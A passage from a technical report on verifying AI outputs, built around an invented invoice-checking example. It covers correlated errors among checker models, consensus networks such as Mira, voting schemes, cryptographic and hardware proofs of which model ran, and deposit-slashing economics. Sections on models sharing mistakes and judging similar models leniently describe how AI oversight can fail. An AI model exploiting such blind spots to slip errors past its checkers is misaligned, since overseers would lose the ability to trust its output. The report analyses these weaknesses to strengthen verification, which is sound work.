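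### Human judgment

Human judgment comes last because it is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. But it can address questions that no other check can, and the other checks use rules and tests that people wrote.

Research mathematics without formal proofs still depends on expert review. First Proof is a challenge in which leading mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some plausible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organizers released the answers, and that proper vetting would take days. According to a later Scientific American article, at least one AI got each of six or seven problems essentially right in a second round, but people had to pick those answers out of a great deal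 of garbage.

Even when a result has a complete formal proof, people still have to check its citations and judge its relevance. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Over the following days, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Poor citation doesn't affect whether the theorems are true, so Lean couldn't have detected it. As for relevance, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

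Human reviewers can fail unnoticed for a long time, because a clerk who approves everything out of habit leaves the same records as a careful one. A company can measure the difference by adding invoices with known errors to the pile. Cost is the bigger obstacle. At an invented price of $20 per review, having clerks check all 10,000 invoices would cost $200,000 a month, more than the $150,000 the errors cost. The company needs a cheaper checker to decide which invoices a clerk should see.

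### One checker on 10,000 invoices

Suppose the cheaper checker has the invented rates from the first section, a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The company then keeps this checker but switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

| | Error rate 3% | Error rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 6 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 485 | about 499 |
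| Share of flags that are real errors | 33% | 4.6% |
| Cost of reviewing the flags | $14,500 | about $10,450 |
| Loss avoided | $120,000 | $12,000 |

With error rate e, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real errors is

ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

The better model reduces the number of real errors flagged but leaves the number of false alarms almost unchanged. One flag in three used to be a real error, and now one in 22 is. With so many false alarms, clerks may well stop reading carefully and catch a smaller share of the real errors. Even if they made no mistakes, the checker would barely pay for itself, and below an error rate of about 0.26% the reviews cost more than they save. To get back to one real error in three flags, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

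The catch rate may also fall when the model improves. Suppose 240 of the original 300 errors were easy to spot and 60 were hard, and the checker catches 90% of the easy ones but only 40% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. If a new model eliminates only the easy errors, the checker catches 24 of the remaining 60, or 40%. The new model makes a fifth as many errors, but the number missed falls only from 60 to 36.

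It also gets harder to measure the checker's catch rate, because the company needs examples of errors to test it on. At an error rate of 3%, a labelled sample of 1,500 invoices contains about 45 errors, and if the checker catches 36 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 66% and 89%. At 0.3%, the company would need 15,000 labelled invoices for an estimate that rough. The company can plant errors instead, but the ones people invent may be easier to spot than the ones a good model makes.

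### Many attempts against an imperfect check

A checker can also help to choose between answers. Take model Y from the previous section, which gets any given invoice right in four runs out of five, and suppose the company picks among its runs with the same imperfect checker, keeping the first answer that passes. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that the answer it keeps is right is

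p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c))

For this model that comes to 95%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so five thousand runs wouldn't make a passing answer any more trustworthy, though they would make it more likely that some answer passes.

The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. Here are the results when each attempt has only a 10% chance of being right, again with invented figures:

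| Attempts allowed | Keeps a right answer | Keeps a wrong answer | Nothing passes | Right with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 52.3% | 20.0% | 41% |
| 20 | 34.5% | 65.3% | 0.2% | 88% |

Most of the extra answers are wrong. With one attempt, the company usually gets nothing and knows it has to do the job some other way. With twenty attempts, it nearly always gets an answer, but that answer is wrong about two times in three. Even if running the model is free, further attempts are worthwhile only if a right answer gains the company at least 1.9 times what a wrong one costs.

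The formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent across attempts. A real checker tends to miss the same kind of error every time, so the ceiling varies from task to task. If the model can't do a task at all, every answer that passes the check is wrong.

Raising the ceiling requires a higher catch rate. With a catch rate of 99% instead of 80%, the answer kept on the hard task is right 91% of the time. False alarms matter less here, because rejecting a correct answer usually just means making another attempt. Lean's catch rate is practically 100% as long as the formal statement is the intended one, so an AI can try a million proofs and safely keep the one that compiles. With only a handful of software tests as the check, the same search would return more and more wrong code that happens to pass.

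## Using several checkers and testing whether they fail together

Adding a second and a third checker can raise the catch rate. The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts is about as old as computing. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that computers and communication links lose or flip single bits all the time, and that people can ignore this only because error correction repairs the damage.

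Groups of computers that keep copies of the same records also rely on spares. A group can survive f breakdowns if it has 2f + 1 machines, because the working ones still form a majority. If the faulty machines may send deliberately misleading messages, the group needs 3f + 1. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply the first rule to language models, on the grounds that a mistaken model isn't trying to defeat the vote. (The people who run the models might be, if they are strangers working for pay.)

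Spares help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two hard disks in one room will burn in the same fire. Two copies of a program have the same bugs, and even programs by separate teams can fail on the same input if both teams misread the same line of the specification.

### Three checkers on the same invoices

Suppose the invoice company uses three checkers with the same invented rates as before. Each misses 20% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct decisions, and a clerk reviews any invoice that at least one checker flags. If the checkers fail independently, all three miss 0.8% of the errors (0.2³), or about 2 of the 300.

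*Shared errors* are errors that several models or checkers make on the same items, so adding checkers doesn't remove them. Suppose each checker misses 20% of the errors, and half of those misses are shared. Then all three checkers miss the same 10% of the errors, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Together, the three miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³ = 10.1% of the errors, or about 30. A hundred such checkers would still miss 30.

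False alarms also increase. If they are independent, the share of correct decisions that at least one checker flags rises from 5% with one checker to 14.3% with three (1 − 0.95³). The company could instead review an invoice only when at least two of the three checkers flag it. The table compares the two rules at $500 per missed error and $20 per review, excluding the cost of running the checkers.

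| | Errors missed | Correct decisions flagged | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 60 | 485 | $44,500 |
| Any of three flags, independent misses | 2 | 1,383 | $34,800 |
| Any of three flags, half the misses shared | 30 | 1,383 | $48,200 |
| Two of three flag, independent misses | 31 | 70 | $22,400 |
| Two of three flag, half the misses shared | 39 | 70 | $26,300 |

If the company reviews everything that any checker flags, the two extra checkers save it about $9,700 a month when misses are independent, but cost it about $3,700 a month when half the misses are shared. The majority rule is cheaper in both cases because it removes nearly all the false alarms. But if each missed error costs more than roughly $3,000, reviewing every flag is cheaper, even when half the misses are shared.

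The checkers may also share false alarms. If they shared half of their false alarms and half of their misses, the cost would be about $39,600 for reviewing every flag and $30,100 for the majority rule.

### How Mira checks an output

Mira, one of the verification networks from the first section, sells this kind of cross-checking as a service. It works roughly like this:

1. The network splits an output into separate claims. blocmates' *Mira Network* describes this as a way to handle code and video as well as simple statements. An explanation of an invoice decision might yield "the order price is $1,200" and "the invoice total is $1,700".
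2. It puts each claim in a standard form, such as a question with the answer yes or no, so that every model judges the same statement and a program can compare the replies.
3. It sends the claims to different nodes, which are computers that independent operators run with various AI models. According to Binance's *What Is Mira (MIRA)?*, no single node sees the whole output, which protects privacy and makes it harder for one operator to manipulate the result.
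4. It combines the nodes' answers and passes a claim if they agree. A node could guess a yes-or-no answer and be right half the time, so operators also risk a deposit.
5. It issues a cryptographically signed certificate. CoinDesk describes the certificate as something that other systems can rely on before they use the output.

Naik says the second step is needed because the models' own versions of a text diverge more as the text gets longer, which makes direct comparison impractical.

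Splitting the output can hide mistakes in reasoning. Suppose the service approves the $1,700 invoice because the contract allows fees for urgent handling. The order price, the invoice total and the existence of the fee clause are all correct, so three nodes can each pass a true claim. But if the contract caps the fee at $100, the approval is still wrong. A node could detect the error only if the network made "the contract allows this fee" a separate claim and sent the contract with it.

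The certificate shows that the models agreed, but how strong that evidence is depends on which models they were. Mira Network's *Mira Console Documentation* lists GPT-4 and Claude among the models behind its fact-checking service. If many operators choose the same few popular models, a hundred nodes may provide only three or four independent checks.

According to IQ.wiki, Mira's white paper argues that no single model can overcome both hallucination and bias. Naik makes the same argument in more detail, saying that carefully selected training data reduces made-up facts but introduces the biases of whoever selected it, while broader data does the reverse. Combining models would help with this if their developers' choices led to different biases, but much less if the developers all trained on similar text.

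Promotional material for Mira claims 97–98% accuracy for dozens of clients, but this report has no independent test to support that figure. A buyer would also need to know how many correct outputs the network rejected and how accurate the outputs were before checking, since 97% would be only a small improvement on 96%.

### What a third model added

The closest published test of Mira's approach is the exam-question experiment by Naik, whom CoinDesk names as a co-founder of Mira. His three models agreed on 45 items, of which 43 were correct (95.6%).

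Naik also tried two models, and the scores he reports imply that they accepted 49 items, 46 of them correct. Adding the third model therefore removed one more error and three more correct items. The difference in accuracy between two and three models was not statistically significant. Accepting an item when any two of the three models agreed gave an accuracy of only 86.9%.

Even the main result is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the three-model accuracy runs from 85.2% to 98.8%, so as many as one accepted item in seven could be wrong. The checkers also weren't fully separate from the model they checked, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and answers and was one of the three models that had to agree. Naik also noticed that models sometimes had to choose an option when none was correct, which could lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

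Other experiments also found that combining answers helps. Patel and colleagues cite one in which researchers asked one model each question several times and took its most common answer, which raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. In another, three models criticized one another's answers until they converged, and accuracy on a test of doctoral-level science rose from 46.9% to 68.2%. Nearly a third of the answers they converged on were still wrong.

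Measuring whether models share errors requires looking at their wrong answers, because overall agreement also counts the questions they both got right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are completely independent. Naik argues that his models were independent enough to catch one another's errors because each pair agreed on only 86% to 90% of the questions, but these are overall agreement rates, so they don't show how many errors the models shared.

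### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They did this for every pair of models in two sets of results. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. The other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

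| | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since people also find some wrong options more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that give the true answer to a wrongly marked question would appear to share an error. This would happen more often with better models.

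Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On Helm, pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 points in this rate. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors. They know of no public link between the two models.

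Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also takes into account how often both models are wrong on the same question. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. Take two invented models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both are right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, κ is 0.28. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie counts as partial agreement.)

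Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain most of this trend. Good models might get only hard questions wrong, and hard questions might mislead all models in the same way, but the researchers found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

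Similar models are also lenient judges of each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, including models from other developers, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too.

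Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures don't transfer directly to current models or to invoices. A free-text answer can be wrong in more ways than an answer to a four-option question, which might make identical mistakes rarer. When a question has only two possible answers, though, two models that are both wrong always agree.

The number of possible answers therefore matters when relying on agreement between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4%. If there are four options and each model picks its wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions. If they agree when both are wrong as often as Kim and colleagues found on Helm, the figure rises to 2.4%. If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", it is the full 4%, because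 two wrong answers always match. Reducing everything to yes-or-no claims makes answers easy to compare, but a network that does this can no longer detect errors when models are wrong in different ways.

If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, other models will catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, even when those errors are no harder to spot.

### Testing checkers on the same errors

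The company can test whether its own three checkers fail together, which leaderboard results can't show, by running all three on the same labelled invoices. A sample of 1,500 invoices with an error rate of 3% contains about 45 errors. With the invented rates from earlier, there would usually be no errors that all three missed if the checkers were independent, and four or five if half their misses were shared. Three or more such errors would be a clear warning, because the chance of that is below 1% if the checkers are independent and about 85% if half their misses are shared.

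Before adding a second checker, the company should ask how many of the errors missed by the first one it would catch. If the two fail independently, the second catches 80% of those errors, or about seven of the nine that the first checker missed in the sample. If half their misses are shared, it catches only 44%, or about four of the nine. Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the company would have to label more invoices or plant errors that resemble those the first checker missed.

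A weaker checker can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a simple program catches only half of all errors, but its misses are independent of the first model's. It then catches half of the errors that the first model misses, compared with 44% for a second model that catches 80% of all errors. The three-way match could be such a program. It fails when the order or delivery record is wrong, while a language model may fail because it misreads a clause or a table. The program is also likely to cost less to run than the second model.

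### Voting at every small step

For a long job, the company can also divide the work into small steps and have several models vote on each one before the next begins. Meyerson and colleagues used this method to complete more than a million steps without an error.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution at once do well up to five or six disks and then fail almost completely.

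The system handles each move like this:

1. It gives a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model has to return the next move and the new position.
2. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these often come from confused reasoning.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next call.

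If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one step in a thousand wrong, which is close to what Meyerson and colleagues observed for short answers. Without voting, it would make about a thousand errors over the puzzle. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer jobs need only a few more votes per step.

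This is strong evidence for building reliability into the system around a model. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini could finish the puzzle at a far lower cost than more advanced reasoning models from the same company, some of which made fewer errors per step. The more accurate models would need fewer votes, but their higher price per call outweighed that saving.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each call contained everything needed for one small move, and a program could tell whether two answers were identical. The right answer was also the most likely one at every step. If the model were instead right only 40% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce its chance of being right to 23%, and requiring a larger lead would reduce it further.

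Errors were not fully independent even on such a uniform task. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs of GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong. But in the full puzzle, the model made repeated errors on some steps for no obvious reason, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these repeated errors. Without that rule, repeating the same mistake on a single step could have ruined the run.

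Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi without errors. They chose the puzzle because they knew every correct move, and they leave planning tasks for future work. In early experiments, they had models break multiplication problems with many digits into smaller parts on their own, and call the results promising.

Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr apply step-by-step voting to business tasks, including handling invoices. Their system breaks a job into small actions and collects five answers for each from inexpensive models. It groups answers that mean the same thing and chooses from the largest group. When the vote is close, it asks for more answers, up to 13. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing, using models that each get 5% of actions wrong.

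Patel and colleagues calculate that number in the paper's appendix from the formula for the chance that most of n independent agents are wrong, but the formula gives a different result for 13 agents, about 1.0 error per million. They don't say how many actions they tested, and confirming such a rate would take almost 900,000 consecutive actions without an error. Also, only about 11% of actions get more than five votes. Even if the system stopped at five votes only when at least four agents agreed, the formula implies that at least four of the five would be wrong about 30 times in a million.

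Shared errors matter much more than these slips. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between agents' errors at about 0.4 when all the agents use the same model, and 0.08 when they use models from different families. Their paper gives an upper bound on the error rate when errors are correlated:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

Here ρ is the correlation, P the error rate of the vote if errors were independent, and p the error rate of a single agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the bound is 0.4%, or about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be less than a tenth of a single agent's error rate, but more than a thousand times the reported figure. The paper claims that 11 agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. For 13 agents, the bound guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

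In one of their examples, the system compared a $47,832.15 invoice with a contract and found a $234.18 overcharge. During the comparison, one of five agents added up a column incorrectly, and four more votes confirmed the majority's total. A spreadsheet would have got the sum right without a vote. Patel and colleagues found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required specialist knowledge that none of the agents had. For example, if none of the 13 agents has seen the contract, they may all approve a charge for urgent handling.

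## Proving which model produced the output

A vote among three models is worth little if all three answers come from the same one. A provider that charges by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* accuses no particular provider, but points out that customers can't detect this under today's terms of service. Providers can also save money in less noticeable ways. *VeriLLM* mentions storing the model's numbers less precisely, pruning parts of the model and compressing its working memory. Any of these could give the invoice service a different error rate from the one it measured.

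The answers give some clues to which model wrote them. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and turned every answer into a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions, where similar meanings lie close together. They report that the distance between the models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. But their formulas add up the distance over all 1,536 dimensions and average the scatter per dimension, which inflates the ratio about 39 times. On a common scale, the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.7. Averages over 25 answers can still tell these models apart, but one answer often can't, especially if it is just "approve".

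### Why two honest runs can differ

Checking an output by running the query again can be unreliable on ordinary software, because the results can differ even when everyone is honest. Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation and the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums into parts. The order in which it combines them can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests it is handling.

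*EigenAI* reports that the scores a model gives to possible next tokens differ by only about 0.0000001 between two generations of Nvidia chips. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different.

### Running the query again

EigenAI tries to remove every source of variation. Each request fixes the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version and the seed for random choices, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. A query then goes through these steps:

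1. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt. The receipt contains a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte does.
2. For a fixed period, anyone can have a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the query. This light audit carries no penalty.
3. Anyone who disputes the result can file a full challenge. The network picks a committee, favouring verifiers with larger stakes, and each member reruns the query on secure hardware. That hardware assembles the decryption key from shares held by several parties.
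4. If at least two thirds of the committee get the same bytes as the operator, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses stake and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chip, every hash matched, and fixing the order of additions slowed inference by only about 1.8%. Hashes from the older A100 chip never matched those from the H100, though the wording may often have been the same, because the hashes covered the model's internal scores as well as its text. Verifiers therefore need the same type of chip as the operator. They also need error-correcting memory, because faulty memory caused mismatches during testing.

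A single honest verifier can detect fraud but can't win the vote alone. If slightly more than a third of a committee votes falsely, even an honest operator loses stake, and part of that money goes to verifiers. So the buyer relies on honest parties holding at least two thirds of the stake, on the secure hardware, and on someone filing a challenge. The verifiers also need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which developers of closed models don't share. *EigenAI* doesn't give the size of the models tested or how much computation a challenge takes, which must be at least one full rerun per committee member.

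### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a committee to show which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights. After each answer, the provider expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. Anyone with the commitment, question and answer can check the proof without rerunning the model or learning its weights.

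The check can be much shorter than the calculation because two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. If a checker compares them at one point chosen at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, it has at most a d/2¹²⁴ chance of missing the difference. Real systems turn the equations into polynomials and combine many checks of this kind. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) estimates that a false claim has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of getting through one round of his system, counting a puzzle that makes each attempt require more computation.

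These proofs need exact integers, so the provider has to convert the model to integer arithmetic and serve that version. Solberg's integer version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B produces the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models score 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An invoice company using an integer version would therefore have to measure that version's error rate.

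The other leading system is FlashProve, a prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as joint work with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
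|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
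| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads aren't directly comparable because Solberg measured against his own software, which can take 2.7 times as long as a standard engine to process prompts. The overhead relative to ordinary inference is therefore more than 50 times. Llama 4 Maverick may not be the largest model anyone has proved, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek.

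Progress has been fast. In April 2025, Yuan and colleagues thought such proofs could not be used in production, partly because one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 13 minutes. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model that FlashProve handles at 110 tokens per second.

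An overhead of 50 times is affordable because inference costs very little compared with a $500 mistake. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, so proving 10,000 invoice decisions of that length would cost $640 a month. The company would also have to store about 1.4 terabytes of proofs and spend 53 hours of processor time checking them.

The remaining limits are more serious. FlashProve's 1,024 tokens may be enough for an invoice and an order, but not for a long contract. It checks only one token of a reply by default. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the model's weights. The invoice service would produce that many in two months, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

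A provider also cannot serve the ordinary floating-point model and prove the integer one afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. That fits tests cited by Solberg, in which the two versions differed at 6.8% or more of positions. If those differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. FlashProve has a looser policy that tolerates some differences, but passing it is weaker evidence. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to prove unmodified floating-point inference, but needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

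With either system, the buyer trusts cryptographic assumptions instead of people, but also has to trust the software. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with Lean proofs, and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. The Navier–Stokes proof has the same problem.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

The third method relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the provider loads the software and the model, the chip computes their hash and signs it with that key. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed software and model. Because nobody has to reproduce the answer, rounding differences don't matter and the provider can serve the ordinary floating-point model.

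The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has broken into the chip or extracted its key. Yuan and colleagues give a slowdown of up to two times, citing a 2025 test of a DeepSeek model. That figure is for ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence of the slowdown on GPUs. They also note that few GPUs have the feature, and that Nvidia's first was the H100.

The most important objection is that verifying that the right model is loaded in the sealed area doesn't prove that it produced each answer, because a provider can answer customers from a different model outside. The design can prevent this if the sealed software signs every request and answer with a key that never leaves the chip.

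Even so, developers have their own reasons to want such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

### Sampling the calculation

Researchers at Offchain Labs, the company behind the Arbitrum blockchain network, and several universities check only a small part of the calculation. In the method of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the weights once. For each query, it also commits to every intermediate value the model computed. The client then does the following:

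1. It picks a random unit in the model's last layer and asks for that unit's value, the values feeding into it and the weights that connect them.
2. It recomputes the unit's value and rejects the answer if the result doesn't fit.
3. It moves to one of the units that fed into the first, chosen at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

The team first tried checking single units at random, but this failed because a substitute model's values often look plausible in the early layers and go wrong only later. Checking a path through all the layers covers those later values and also ties the output to the actual question. Rounding is less of a problem than in a full rerun because the client recomputes each unit from values the provider has already committed to, so small differences can't build up from layer to layer. A small tolerance should therefore be enough.

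Producing a sampling proof took milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters. The full proof system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a query on the same model. But the sampling proof is larger than zkLLM's 183 kB proof, and it reveals parts of the model.

The method also guarantees less. It is meant to detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the agreed one, so a lightly compressed copy, which a provider might well prefer to run, is harder to rule out. The team tried several ways to forge the intermediate values and none worked, but someone could still find one that does.

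Repeated checks make up for some of this. If a share q of the possible paths would expose a substitution, checking m random paths will miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1% and the company checks one random path per invoice. It will probably miss any single substitution, but a provider that cheats on 1,000 of the month's 10,000 invoices has less than a 0.01% chance of escaping detection.

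Anchuri and colleagues also describe a procedure that finds the exact step where two servers running the same query disagree, provided at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee compares the values they recorded halfway through the calculation. If those match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left, then computes it to see who is right. Narrowing a trillion steps down to one takes about 40 rounds.

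This dispute procedure can catch even one altered step, but every query has to run twice, and it misses a false answer that both servers give. It also needs deterministic software, because otherwise the referee may spend 40 rounds tracking down a rounding difference between two honest servers.

### What proof of the model is worth

Even a perfect proof links an answer only to a fingerprint of the model's weights, not to the model's name. For an open model, anyone can compute the fingerprint from the published weights. For a closed model, the buyer learns only that the same model answered each time, unless someone independent has tested the model with that fingerprint. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, describes matching answers to a tested model as a promising use of such proofs, because participants want auditors to know whether the model in service is the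 one that outsiders evaluated.

The invoice company has the same interest, because its measured error rate of 3% applies only to the model it tested. If the provider switched to a model with a 6% error rate, the company would lose another $150,000 a month. It could check for such a change by labelling about 750 invoices every month, but at $20 each that would cost $15,000, compared with $640 for the proofs. However, labelling would also show whether the invoices had become harder, which a proof of computation cannot do.

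Evidence of which model ran also provides a definite basis for applying a penalty rule, and it could help a court establish what happened. But a proof is still valid when the agreed model gives a wrong answer. In a dispute over the $1,700 invoice, the provider might even use the proof to defend itself, by showing that it ran the model the company had ordered.

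## Requiring a deposit that is lost on failure

Proving that a provider ran the wrong model does little good if the provider loses nothing. Suing may cost more than the job was worth, and on an open network the provider may be anonymous. Some networks therefore take a deposit from every provider and keep part of it if re-running the job shows that the provider cheated.

### How large the deposit must be

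Take a provider that does one large job a day and could save $200 a day by secretly running a cheaper model. (The dollar figures in this example are invented.) The network re-runs each job with probability c, the audit rate. If the results don't match, it takes a share a of the provider's stake S. A day of cheating therefore costs the provider caS on average, and cheating doesn't pay as long as

caS ≥ D

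where D is the saving. With an audit rate of 1% and a slashed share of 20%, the stake has to be at least $200 / (0.01 × 0.2) = $100,000. Each detection then costs $20,000, or a hundred days of savings, because the network catches only one day's cheating in a hundred.

A network can choose between larger stakes and more audits. With an audit rate of 10%, a stake of $10,000 is enough, but the network has to re-run ten times as many jobs as it would at 1%. If a re-run costs $400 and the provider could have earned 6% a year on its stake, the 1% rate costs about $20 a day in total and the 10% rate about $42. The cheapest rate is around 2%, at $16 a day.

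The formula also needs a known audit rate, which some networks lack. In *EigenAI*, an operator loses stake only if somebody files a full challenge, since the cheaper random audits carry no penalty. The paper concludes that cheating loses money at any reasonable probability of a challenge. But if an operator saves $200 by cheating and loses $20,000 when caught, cheating is profitable whenever that probability is below about 1%.

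### Cheating day after day

The condition above compares one day's saving with one day's expected penalty. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen show that meeting this condition isn't enough when a provider can cheat every day. The provider loses 20% of its $100,000 deposit the first time the network catches it, 20% of the remaining $80,000 the second time, and so on. The penalties shrink, but the provider still saves $200 a day by cheating.

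Let d be the weight that the provider gives to the next round compared with this one. It is roughly the probability that the provider will still be in business on the network tomorrow. A provider that always cheats saves D/(1 − d) in total. Its expected stake falls by a fraction ca each round, so its expected penalties add up to caS/(1 − d(1 − ca)). The penalties are at least as large as the savings only if

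caS ≥ D × (1 + dca/(1 − d))

With the audit rate and slashed share from the example, this gives:

| d | Average rounds in business | Multiplier | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.038 | $103,800 |
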